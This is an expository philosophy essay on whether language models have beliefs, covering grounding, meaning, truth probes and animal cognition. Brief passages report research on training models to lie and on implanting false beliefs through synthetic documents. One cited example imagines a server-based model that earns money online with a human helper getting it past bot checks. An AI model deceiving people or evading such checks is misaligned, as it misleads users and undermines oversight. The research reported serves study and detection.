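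### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

If speaking requires intentions, nobody can use the fact that a chatbot speaks to prove that it has intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use this idea to argue that chatbots say nothing at all. They give the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her hearers will naturally take her to mean the equipment, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said.

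Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the point to words in general. A sound or mark has no meaning in itself and can belong to different sets of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto and about the back of a car in London. A speaker has to be using one set of conventions rather than the other, but her intention to do so need not be conscious. Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and she has all the intention she needs if the animal concept is the one that leads her to speak.

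In their view, a language model lacks even this much. It receives text as tokens, which often fail to match words or other units of meaning, and the letters "bat" get the same number in either sense. Networks of the same design can process protein sequences, so nothing marks the network's numbers as standing for language. Training rewards the network only for predicting tokens, and a program then picks each token partly at random. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the outputs have only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. People can still learn from such text. If someone asks whether any mammals fly and the chatbot mentions bats, she will sensibly take "bats" to mean the animals, because that makes the answer relevant and true.

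Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Cappelen and Dever that anything that answers questions has intentions. Cappelen and Dever infer that models have intentions from the fact that they answer questions, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that models have no intentions and therefore don't answer questions at all. So the dispute depends on how good the evidence is that models lack intentions.

Part of that evidence is weak. The letters "bat" may get the same number whenever they enter the network, but attention then produces activations that depend on the context. The activations for "bat" will differ between a text that opens with a cave and one that opens with an umpire, and the difference can affect whether the model goes on to describe an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as an inner state that explains what the speaker says, so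 these activations are at least candidates for implicit intentions. They can reply that any set of numbers has many possible interpretations, and that nothing makes these ones about real bats. But that objection is about grounding, and it would apply equally to a model whose activations distinguished the two senses perfectly.

Their point about randomness is harder to dismiss. Sita can choose between several wordings, but all of them express what she believes, whereas a program chooses among tokens that may lead to contradictory answers.

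In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green denies that words must lack meaning if whatever produces them lacks intentions. He uses three terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speaker performs a phatic act by uttering words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. She performs a locutionary act if she also understands what the words mean, and an illocutionary act if she commits herself to something by uttering them, for instance by making a claim. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it is Swahili for "the dog barks". As long as he treated the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, he would have performed a phatic act, and the sentence would still be about a dog. Dust that settled into the shapes of the same letters would not form words.

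Green concludes from good evidence of language models' sensitivity to grammar that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings, whether or not the models have any intentions. He leaves open whether they also understand or claim anything. This is a good argument against the conclusion that the outputs are meaningless. However, the usual meaning of "bat" includes both the animal and the equipment, so a phatic act does not determine which one an output is about. The argument also gives Cappelen and Dever very little support, because if words can keep their meaning when the one producing them understands nothing, then meaningful output is compatible with having no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever need the chatbot to claim that Paris is the capital of France, and on Green's account meaningful words do not guarantee a claim.

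### A machine that looks up every reply

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test of a fixed length without thinking. He supposed that programmers had written down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour of typing, and stored them all in the machine. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought such a machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

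No actual language model could work from a list like Block's, because the list would be far too long. If the judge sends ten messages of twenty words each, and there are only ten sensible choices for each word, then there are 10²⁰ possible messages and 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of ten, each of which needs a stored reply. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights could store only a tiny fraction of those replies, so it must compute most of them from features that many conversations share. Erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations harms its grammar generally, whereas deleting one entry from Block's list would spoil only the conversations that use it.

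The example still shows that no finite stretch of good conversation logically guarantees beliefs, since two machines could produce the same hour of text in different ways. This is awkward for an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour, because the best way to predict the lookup machine's next reply would be to treat it as a person with opinions. Cappelen and Dever avoid this difficulty because they say only that conversation is strong evidence of a mind. Similarly, finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand is good evidence that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there.

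Their reply addresses the mere possibility of Block's machine. But real models do memorise some passages and familiar questions, so they work partly like Block's lookup machine, and a correct answer to a question that appears all over the internet may be memorised. A correct answer is better evidence of belief if nobody has asked the question before, or if the model still answers correctly when the question is reworded. Examining how the model arrived at the answer provides better evidence still.

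### Whether a model's answers form a stable pattern

Interpreting someone requires a pattern to interpret. If a man says at breakfast that the cat is in the maple, at noon that it isn't, and in the evening that it depends how you ask, his neighbours will soon stop trying to work out what he believes. A model whose answers shift with the wording of the question, or with the luck of sampling, raises the same problem. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in models from their behaviour alone. They propose to look for an inner state that marks sentences as true or false, since researchers can read and alter any of a model's activations. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

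- Accuracy means that the state usually marks true sentences as true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Whether Paris is in France is a suitable test, but free will is not. The reason for this standard is that beliefs should help to explain why the model does well, and mostly false ones would not.
- Coherence means that the markings fit together logically and survive rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same marking. The method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
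- Uniformity means that the same kind of state does this job for cities, numbers, plants and everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly a matter of convenience, because a model could keep track of truth in a different way for each subject, and researchers would then find it hard to read.
- Use means that the model relies on the state when it produces text. Suppose it advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state.

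Accuracy is not enough by itself, because the true sentences in a list of settled facts usually share many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Coherence doesn't separate these properties from truth well either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent. Use is the standard closest to the ordinary idea of belief but the hardest to test, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goals. A model that aims to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one.

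Early attempts to find such a state went badly. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a feature in a model's activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones and reported high accuracy. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested these probes, and another method that relied on coherence, on LLaMA 30b (the model is named in the accompanying post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). The original sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had also been trained on some other negated sentences.

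If half of the sentences are true, guessing would score about 50 per cent. A probe could also get this score by detecting how well the main words go together. It would correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" as true, but would wrongly label "Paris is not the capital of France" as true too.

More recent work has tried to find out whether the failure lies in the probes or in the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the model matters more. It trains probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tests them on the negations of those sentences, so that the facts stay the same and only the syntax changes. It uses four kinds of probe on Llama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, including versions trained to follow instructions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes such work as finding that probes carried over well to simple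 logical transformations of a sentence, but less well to harder sets of questions such as TriviaQA and MMLU, which consists of examination questions. The failure with "not" therefore does not seem to be a permanent feature of language models.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* itself reports that a probe trained on one task generalises poorly to other layers, other instructions and harder tasks. The probe's accuracy drops markedly when judging a sentence takes even a few steps of computation. These results are a problem for uniformity, but less clearly for belief. A person also has to work out whether a long sum is correct before believing the answer, and a probe on an early layer may be reading the network before it has finished the computation.

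Asking a model can work about as well as reading its activations. Anthropic had models judge whether their own earlier statements were truthful, including lies it had trained them to tell. Their average score was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anthropic also tried probes that look for signs of truth in a model's activations, but its best detector, which scored 0.88, was a model given extra honesty training and then asked directly. The models could therefore tell many of their own falsehoods from truths, which gives some support for taking their considered answers seriously. But they were wrong too often for a single answer to prove what a model believes.

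Researchers have also implanted false beliefs in language models to see how firmly those beliefs hold. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a false claim for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines what makes this effective. Its experiments start with poor documents that contradict each other, state the claim vaguely and contain leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revises them, improving different features in different versions. Consistency between documents and direct statement of the claim mattered most, realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the source made little difference.

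The finding about credibility does not fit well with the usual account of belief, on which beliefs should respond to evidence. A sensible person gives less weight to an anonymous leaflet than to a textbook. But people also come to believe things because they hear them often, so the finding is better evidence that models form beliefs poorly than that they have none.

How firmly a model holds to a claim under challenge can depend on whether the claim came from its training or its prompt. For *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained 25 models on one false claim each, using 10,000 documents per claim. They also trained a single model on many claims, using 200 to 500 documents per claim and stating the claim in instructions above each document. This was meant to let them give the model a new claim later in its prompt, and it worked better than putting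 the claim in an ordinary model's prompt. But when a user pushed back over several turns, the model gave up claims from its prompt more easily than the 25 models gave up the claims in their training documents.

A claim in the prompt influences what a model writes, but the model will usually drop it without much argument. If a user tells a chatbot that her cat is in the oak, its next few replies will take this for granted. It seems better to call that a working assumption than a belief, as when a person goes along with something for the sake of a conversation. What a model learned in training is a better candidate for belief, particularly on subjects where its answers stay the same when users reword the question or push back.

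### Why a token probability is not a degree of belief

People believe some things more firmly than others, and philosophers call these degrees of belief credences. A credence of 0.7 that the cat is in the maple means being 70 per cent confident of it. One way to find out a person's credence is to pay her in a way that rewards honest reports. If she reports x, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the cat is there and 1 − x² dollars if it isn't. With a credence of 0.7, she can expect 79 cents if she reports 0.7, 75 cents if she reports 0.5, and 70 cents if she reports complete certainty, so she does best by reporting honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not want it.

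A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, but these probabilities should not be read as credences about the world. Suppose a user has said that her cat probably ran up the maple, and the chatbot's reply so far is "Your cat is in the". With invented figures, the model gives 0.50 to "maple", 0.40 to "tree" and 0.10 to "garden". The 0.50 does not mean that the model is 50 per cent confident that the cat is in the maple. The three words compete as ways of continuing the sentence, but the claims they would produce could all be true, since a cat in the maple may well be in a tree and in the garden.

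Asking a yes-or-no question removes some of this trouble. If the user asks whether the cat is in the maple, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.85, but then the same claim has two different probabilities, and there is no more reason to treat one as the model's credence than the other. Even 0.85 is the probability of a word, so it could rise because post-training has favoured agreeable replies, without any change in how the model represents where the cat is. If the user asks for a story in which the moon is made of cheese, the model may give "cheese" a very high probability even though it answers correctly whenever anyone asks seriously about the moon.

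Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street (2024), in *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models*, find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, despite difficulties of this kind, though they think the evidence is inconclusive. They doubt the methods researchers use to measure credences, which may fail to track them even if models have them. Most published figures for a model's confidence could then be wrong. Researchers can partly check these figures by testing whether they are coherent. Credences should obey the laws of probability, so a model's confidence that the cat is in the maple should never exceed its confidence that the cat is in a tree.

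### What follows for animals without speech

The view that competent speech is enough for belief leaves open whether Malcolm's dog has beliefs, because there may be other ways to have them. To deny that animals have beliefs, someone who holds this view must add a further claim, such as Davidson's claim that language is also necessary.

In practice, defenders of this view attribute beliefs to animals too. Cappelen and Dever rely on people's skill at recognising minds, and one of their examples is the judgement that your dog believes you are about to feed it. Lederman and Mahowald say that rabbits, spiders and possibly even fish have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their interpretationist argument also applies to the dog at the oak. People have been judging what dogs think for thousands of years, and have had many chances to find out when they were wrong about what a dog would do. Anyone who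 trusts people's judgement that a chatbot has beliefs therefore has at least as much reason to trust their judgement that a dog does.

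## The view that belief requires contact with the world

Hattiangadi and Schoubye objected that nothing ties a model's activations for "bat" to real bats. The grounding criterion makes such a tie a requirement for belief, so a state is a belief about cats only if it is suitably connected to cats. A dog is connected to cats through its eyes and nose. The main dispute is whether a language model's connection, which runs through other people's sentences, is also suitable. Meeting the requirement would not be enough for belief, since a photograph of a cat is suitably connected to the cat but has no beliefs.

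### The dictionary and the room

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as codebreakers do, by guessing that the texts concern familiar things, but a learner with no first language could not. Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning from a learned ability to recognise things by the senses, while others can be defined using those words. A person who can recognise horses and stripes could pick out her first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes", so a speaker need not have met everything she talks about. But a text-only model recognises nothing by the senses, so on this account it has no grounded words from which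 the others could get their meaning.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, had already used Chinese for a similar purpose. His target was a program that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back when he is given others. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story and questions about it, or that the shapes he hands back are answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

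The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, so the system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

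Another reply comes closer to the grounding criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the "robot reply" with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to whatever it has the right causal link to. If the man in the room lacks only such links, a robot with a camera and limbs could supply them. Searle rejected this too, because the camera's signals could reach the man as more shapes, and he wouldn't know where they came from. Searle held that thinking requires causal powers equal to those of a brain, and he believed that animals as well as people have them. The Chinese Room is therefore an argument that a program alone is not enough for understanding, and it gives no particular support to the idea that what is missing is contact with the world.

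### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

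The octopus handles small talk well. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus has never learned which objects the words "coconut" and "rope" name, so it repeats something B used to say in similar-looking exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer.

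Bender and Koller's conclusion does not depend on the bear. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers use them to convey, which concern things outside language. Understanding an expression means getting from it to the intent. The octopus could satisfy this definition if it had worked out the relation by listening, so Bender and Koller need the further premise that expressions alone carry too little information to reveal the intents they are paired with. If that is true, more listening won't help, and Bender and Koller say the same about larger amounts of text.

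Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour has not held up well. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say, but a model can compute its replies instead. A defender of their view can accept all this and still say that good advice about bears does not show that the model's word "bear" is about bears.

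The argument also covers less than people often suppose, because Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict text. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from extra information, such as labels showing that one sentence follows from another. Post-training adds roughly this sort of information through human judgements about which answers are good, so the argument does not strictly apply to a post-trained chatbot.

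### What a learner can get from assertions

Text carries some information about the world, since people tend to write what they take to be true. From "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", a reader can learn that two descriptions refer to one animal. Similarly, a programmer may write a test asserting that a variable equals 3 after another line has set it to 3. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a learner could get from such assertions.

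They gave their imaginary learner more help than any text would. It can pick any two expressions and any context, and an oracle truthfully tells it whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, compares two representations and must determine whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If this procedure is always right, the learner has emulated the language.

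Merrill and colleagues first proved that emulation is possible for every "strongly transparent" language, in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner uses the oracle to compare an expression with every possible string in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, then records that string's position as the expression's label. If "4" is the fifth string and the first with its value, "2+2" and "1+3" both get the label 5. The second procedure then only has to check whether two labels match.

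Their second theorem describes a case where the learner must fail. It uses a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. A program in the language contains a finite number n and prints whether n is less than M. The learner has to determine whether "n is less than M" always has the same value as "True". It can query an oracle about many values of n, but only finitely many. If the largest value it tried was 1,000 and the oracle answered yes every time, M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. The learner's representations will be the same in both cases, but the correct answers differ at n = 1,001, so it must be wrong about one of the two languages.

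The result is correct, but it shows less about the senses than its use in this debate suggests. A human programmer who had only the oracle's answers could not find M either. Sight would help her only if M were written down somewhere she could look it up. The theorem also requires the learner to make no mistakes over an infinite range. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a limit of one million. They state that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder because the value of "that cat" depends on the surroundings as well as the text.

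Actual models do seem to perform worse on such languages. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models became substantially worse at emulating meaning when an expression's value could change with its context. These were 2022 models, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

The positive theorem raises a more serious difficulty for text-only models, because the learner finds out which expressions have the same value but not what that value is. The learner labelled "2+2" with a 5, but it could have used any other label, provided that it gave the same one to everything with the same value. If someone exchanged the numbers four and seven throughout the language, so that "4", "2+2" and "1+3" all stood for seven, the oracle would give the same answers as before.

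### Swapping the colours

Relations among words can narrow down what the words mean. Suppose a learner who has never seen a colour reads that red shades into yellow, yellow into green, green into blue, and blue into red, but that no colour lies directly between red and green or between yellow and blue. The four colour words therefore form a ring, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue.

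There are 24 ways to assign four words to four colours, but the ring rules out most of them. The word "red" could go to any of the four colours, and "green" must then go to the one opposite. That leaves two places for "yellow", and "blue" takes the last one. So 4 × 2 = 8 assignments fit everything the learner has read. In one of them, "red" means green and "green" means red, and every sentence about which colours shade into which is still true.

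The ring is unusually regular. Real colours also differ in other ways that people write about. If the texts also say that yellow is the lightest of the four, then "yellow" must mean yellow and "blue" must mean blue, which leaves only the correct assignment and the one that swaps red and green. If the texts add that red and yellow are warm and the other two are cool, only the correct assignment fits. Less regular relations permit fewer swaps. Experiments on colour and space suggest that models do learn such uneven structure from text.

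But "lightest" and "warm" are words too, and the last step assumed that the learner knew what "warm" means. If "warm" is also open to reinterpretation, somebody can swap the meanings of "red" and "green", let "warm" apply to green and yellow, and make all the sentences true again. A swap carried through the whole vocabulary can't be detected from the text alone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the general point in 1981 by showing how to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence stays true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

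Such reinterpretations are contrived, and a learner who could see the colours would never consider them. She could match the pattern in the texts with the pattern in front of her. Something like this works between languages. Bender and Koller mention translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them, and concede that very accurate systems of this kind would seem to count against their view. But such a system has two patterns to compare, while a text-only model has just one.

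Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, make a similar distinction. They compare a language to a shared codebook in which words are index entries. Text contains the entries and the relations between them, but the senses have to supply what the entries stand for. They also compare a text-only model with people born blind, who learn from conversation what animals look like. What these people know mostly agrees with what sighted people know, but differs on colour. The comparison is helpful, though a blind person has touched and heard cats, and can use those experiences to make sense of the rest. Also, nobody would deny that a blind woman believes that ripe bananas are yellow. If her belief is about yellow, something other than her own experience of colour must make it so.

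### Inherited reference

A speaker's contact with a thing may come through the community that taught her the word for it. On a view that the philosopher Saul Kripke made popular, someone gives a thing a name and others pass it on. Later speakers who use the name refer to that thing even if they know little about it. Putnam added that experts help fix what words mean for everyone else. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say something false about elms, because her word "elm" means what botanists mean by it.

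Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes how others have applied this view to language models. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the strings of letters models are trained on have a history, in which people used them to talk about particular things. A model's "Napoleon" could therefore refer to Napoleon for the same reason a schoolchild's does. Steffen Koch argues that words in generated text can inherit reference this way, at least for proper names and some related terms.

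This reply answers the permutation problem without solving the learner's puzzle. Perhaps no text could show a reader which colour "red" stands for, but English speakers have used the word for red things, and on this view that history determines what it refers to. Likewise, when the octopus types "coconut", the word would refer to coconuts, even though the octopus could not recognise one.

The chain alone doesn't determine what a name refers to, however. Suppose a woman reads about the emperor and names her cat Napoleon. The name reached her through the same chain, but she now uses it for the cat. Kripke explained such cases by saying that a speaker who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. If models have no intentions, this explanation fails for them. Jessica Pepp has defended a version of the view on which a model's words can refer without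 any intentions on the model's part. Models do seem to have some replacement for intention. If a user writes that Napoleon has run up the maple, a competent model will write about a cat, and if she asks about Waterloo, it will write about the emperor. Its response depends on the chain leading back to the cat in the first case and the chain leading back to the emperor in the second.

Rhee accepts that reference can pass through language but thinks a chain explains too little about how a model manages such cases. People associate many descriptions, inferences and uses with a name, and the chain does not explain how a network stores these or selects the ones that fit, such as those for Paris, France, rather than Paris, Texas. He argues that training turns patterns in human usage into stable numerical relations, which give the model a derivative kind of reference but no understanding.

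### Meaning as a role among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill look for meaning inside the model, using conceptual-role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. For example, someone has the concept of an aunt if she can connect it correctly to the concepts of a sister, a parent and a child. Language models learn many such relations, so on this view their inner states can have some of the meaning that human concepts have.

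The view is convincing for "aunt" and even more so for "prime number", where there seems to be little to know beyond the relations. It is less convincing for "red". In the regular ring of four colours, "red" and "green" have the same role, so the view implies that they mean the same. Adding irregular facts gives them different roles but does not explain why either role belongs to a colour, since a composer could arrange four sounds in the same relations.

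Many defenders of conceptual roles would accept this, because they always took those roles to extend beyond language. In the version Ned Block defended in 1986, a concept's role includes how it helps to connect what a creature perceives with what it does. Part of the role of "red" is that red things cause people to apply it, and that people stop at red lights. A text-only model has the connections between "red" and other words, but not the connections to perception and action. It may therefore share our concept of a prime number without sharing our concept of red.

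Floridi and colleagues reject Piantadosi and Hill's argument altogether. They accept that models' inner states are systematically related but deny that these relations amount to meaning, because human concepts get their roles partly from bodily experience and from people holding one another to account. This assumes a good deal, since if roles are what matter, two systems with the same roles have the same concepts, however each acquired those roles. Floridi and colleagues would have a stronger argument if they said, with Block, that the roles differ between humans and models.

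### Selection by training

The third reply comes from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who call the modern version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem because language models compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. As Rhee explains their position, an inner state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, and the system's history must have given it the function of carrying that information.

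The second condition needs explaining, since things can carry information without being about anything. Tree rings carry information about rainfall, but a misleadingly thin ring is not a mistake. Having a function makes mistakes possible. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. Similarly, a state that exists because it kept track of where cats go has failed if it represents the cat as being in the wrong tree.

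Post-training could supply such a history, since it favours the answers that human raters prefer. If raters prefer accurate answers about cats more often, and an inner state helps produce those answers by tracking facts about cats, then training preserves that state because it tracks those facts. The model needs no camera or body for this, because information about cats can reach it through people who have seen them, and the raters' preferences connect success with the facts. Floridi and colleagues report that Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining alone may be enough in some limited domains.

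The reply is weakest where training depends on human raters. Suppose that most raters wrongly believe that cats never climb maples. A model that tracks what cats do will then give answers that are rated lower than those of a model that tracks what raters think. Where the raters are right, both models do equally well, and we can't tell from the training record which of them was selected. The inner state may therefore have the function of tracking opinions about cats. This is less of a problem when something other than opinion decides the outcome. Developers also train models on programming tasks, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and this training clearly favours states that track how the code behaves. The reply is therefore stronger for a model's beliefs about code than for its beliefs about cats.

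Floridi and colleagues object that any such tracking depends on the people who first connected words with things. That is true, but much of what people know about Napoleon depends on others in the same way. Whether actual models contain inner states that track facts is a separate question, and only experiments can answer it.

### From words to beliefs

Even if one of these replies succeeds and a text-only model's word "cat" refers to cats, the model may still have no beliefs about them. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod distinguishes linguistic content, which words and sentences have, from mental content, which states of mind have. He argues that a model's output can be meaningful because it belongs to an existing language, even if the model fails every reasonable test for having states of mind that are about things.

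The reply that appeals to inherited reference is about words. It says that a chatbot's sentences can refer to things in the same way as a photocopied page about Shakespeare, in Lederman and Mahowald's example, and nobody concludes from such a page that the photocopier has beliefs. The replies that appeal to conceptual roles and selection by training are about inner states, so they bear on belief more directly. But an inner state that is about cats might only help the model write about them. To be a belief, it would also have to be a state in which the model takes something to be true, and it would have to affect what the model infers and does.

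The dog, by contrast, has no words and so no linguistic content, but its inner states have the right kind of causes. A cat ran across the garden, light and scent from the cat changed something in the dog, and that change sent the dog to the oak. The criterion can also explain how the dog can be wrong about this particular cat. The dog's state is about the cat because the cat caused it, even though the state places the cat in the wrong tree.

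Causes alone do not determine what the dog's state is about either. A fur hat blowing across the lawn might set off the same chase. If the dog's state is about whatever sets it off, then it is about cats or hats, and a dog that chases a hat has made no mistake. Selection also helps exclude hats, since dogs' ancestors benefited from chasing small animals but not from chasing hats. But that history does not distinguish cats from other small animals that run. Davidson would say that only talking to someone else could pick out one cause. Someone who rejects that view can still accept that the dog has beliefs about things around it, with content too coarse to state accurately in English.

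The model's position changes once a user tells it about the cat. She sees the cat and writes a message about it, and the message causes activations in the network. This causal chain is longer than the dog's and depends on her eyesight and honesty, but it begins with the cat. A friend who hears the same story over the telephone has no better connection to the cat, yet she forms a belief about where it is. Unlike the model, she also has plenty of her own experience of cats. The grounding criterion favours the dog most clearly if it requires each believer to have some experience of this kind, and much less clearly if a link through other people is enough.

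### Bypassing the problem, or solving it without a body

Floridi and colleagues think that an indirect link to the world through other people is not enough. In their view, language models avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they work with text that people have already grounded. A model trained on such text learns patterns in how people describe the world. As they put it, the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", but not that Paris is the capital of France.

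It is hard to distinguish knowing a fact from knowing what others say in a way that excludes models but not people. Most pupils learn about Paris from teachers and books, and we say they know that it is the capital of France, not merely that others say so. Floridi and colleagues can reply that pupils have seen towns and maps and will be held responsible for their answers. The difference would then be one of background, some of which a model could acquire. Floridi and colleagues accept that a system with perception or a body, even in a limited domain, would be a step towards a partial solution.

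Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think that intelligence requires contact with the world but not a physical body. They define intelligence by four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. Citing language models as evidence, they hold that prediction doesn't require grounding, which means consistent links between symbols and something outside them, but that the other three abilities do. Those links can be to a digital environment, as long as the system can act there and observe the results. Their example is a language model that lives on a server, writes its own tools and has to earn money on the internet, with a human helper to get it past checks for bots.

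If the argument carries over to belief, such a system can have beliefs about files, but it is unclear whether it can have beliefs about cats. The system creates a file, looks for it, deletes it and finds that it has gone, so its word "file" is connected to files about as well as the dog's state is connected to the cat. It has no such contact with cats, because the server holds only pictures of them and sentences about them.

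## The view that belief requires action

In his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a chicken that stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after bad experiences with it. He allowed that someone might say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. On this view, the belief is about poison because of both the chicken's past experiences and its present behavior.

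Ramsey proposed to identify the content of such a belief by asking when the behaviour is useful. Avoiding the caterpillars keeps the chicken well if they are poisonous but makes it miss a meal if they are harmless, so avoiding them is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that any actions related to a fact in this way might count as a belief in that fact. On this account, an animal can have beliefs without language, and it can be wrong, as when a chicken avoids harmless caterpillars. The account also fits Malcolm's dog, because barking up the oak is useful to the dog only if the cat is there.

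Taken alone, the account counts too many things as beliefs. Blinking when a fly heads for the eye is useful if and only if the fly is about to hit, but hardly anyone would call a blink a belief. The account also rests on an unstated assumption about what the creature wants. Someone who wanted to make herself ill to get out of an exam would eat the caterpillar because she believed it was poisonous. Ramsey soon moved on to beliefs that people express in words, though he thought these too were important for their causes and especially their effects.

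### Why belief and desire come as a pair

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote two definitions that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave in 1984. In paraphrase:

- A creature desires something if it tends to do what would bring that thing about, supposing its beliefs were true.
- A creature believes something if it tends to do what would get it what it desires, supposing that this belief and its other beliefs were true.

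Each definition includes the other state because a single action never reveals just one of them. The dog that runs to the oak may want the cat and believe the cat is up the oak. But a dog that feared the cat and believed it was up the maple might also run to the oak. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs to see more of the dog's behaviour, such as chasing the cat across the garden beforehand and barking up into the branches afterwards.

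The definitions of belief and desire can be tested together by observation, although they can look circular because each depends on the other. Changing what an animal has reason to believe, while leaving its desires alone, should affect its behaviour differently from changing its desires and leaving its beliefs alone. A blink at an approaching fly would fail both tests, because it happens whatever the person wants and even if she knows there is a sheet of glass in front of the fly.

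### Worms, peanuts and scrub jays

Western scrub jays bury food and dig it up later. The psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit in an experiment they published in 1998. Jays prefer wax worms, the larvae of wax moths, to peanuts, but the worms rot and peanuts keep. *Time in mind* explains that the birds had grown up in captivity, so the experimenters could control what each bird learned about rotting.

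In each trial, a jay buried one food in half of a tray of sand while a cover blocked the other half. After 120 hours, it buried the other food in the half that had been covered. Four hours later, it could search both halves. Worms had therefore been in the sand for 4 hours if the jay buried them second, and for 124 hours if it buried them first. In earlier trials, the birds in the main group had found that worms were still good after 4 hours and foul after 124. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds could not see or smell what they had buried.

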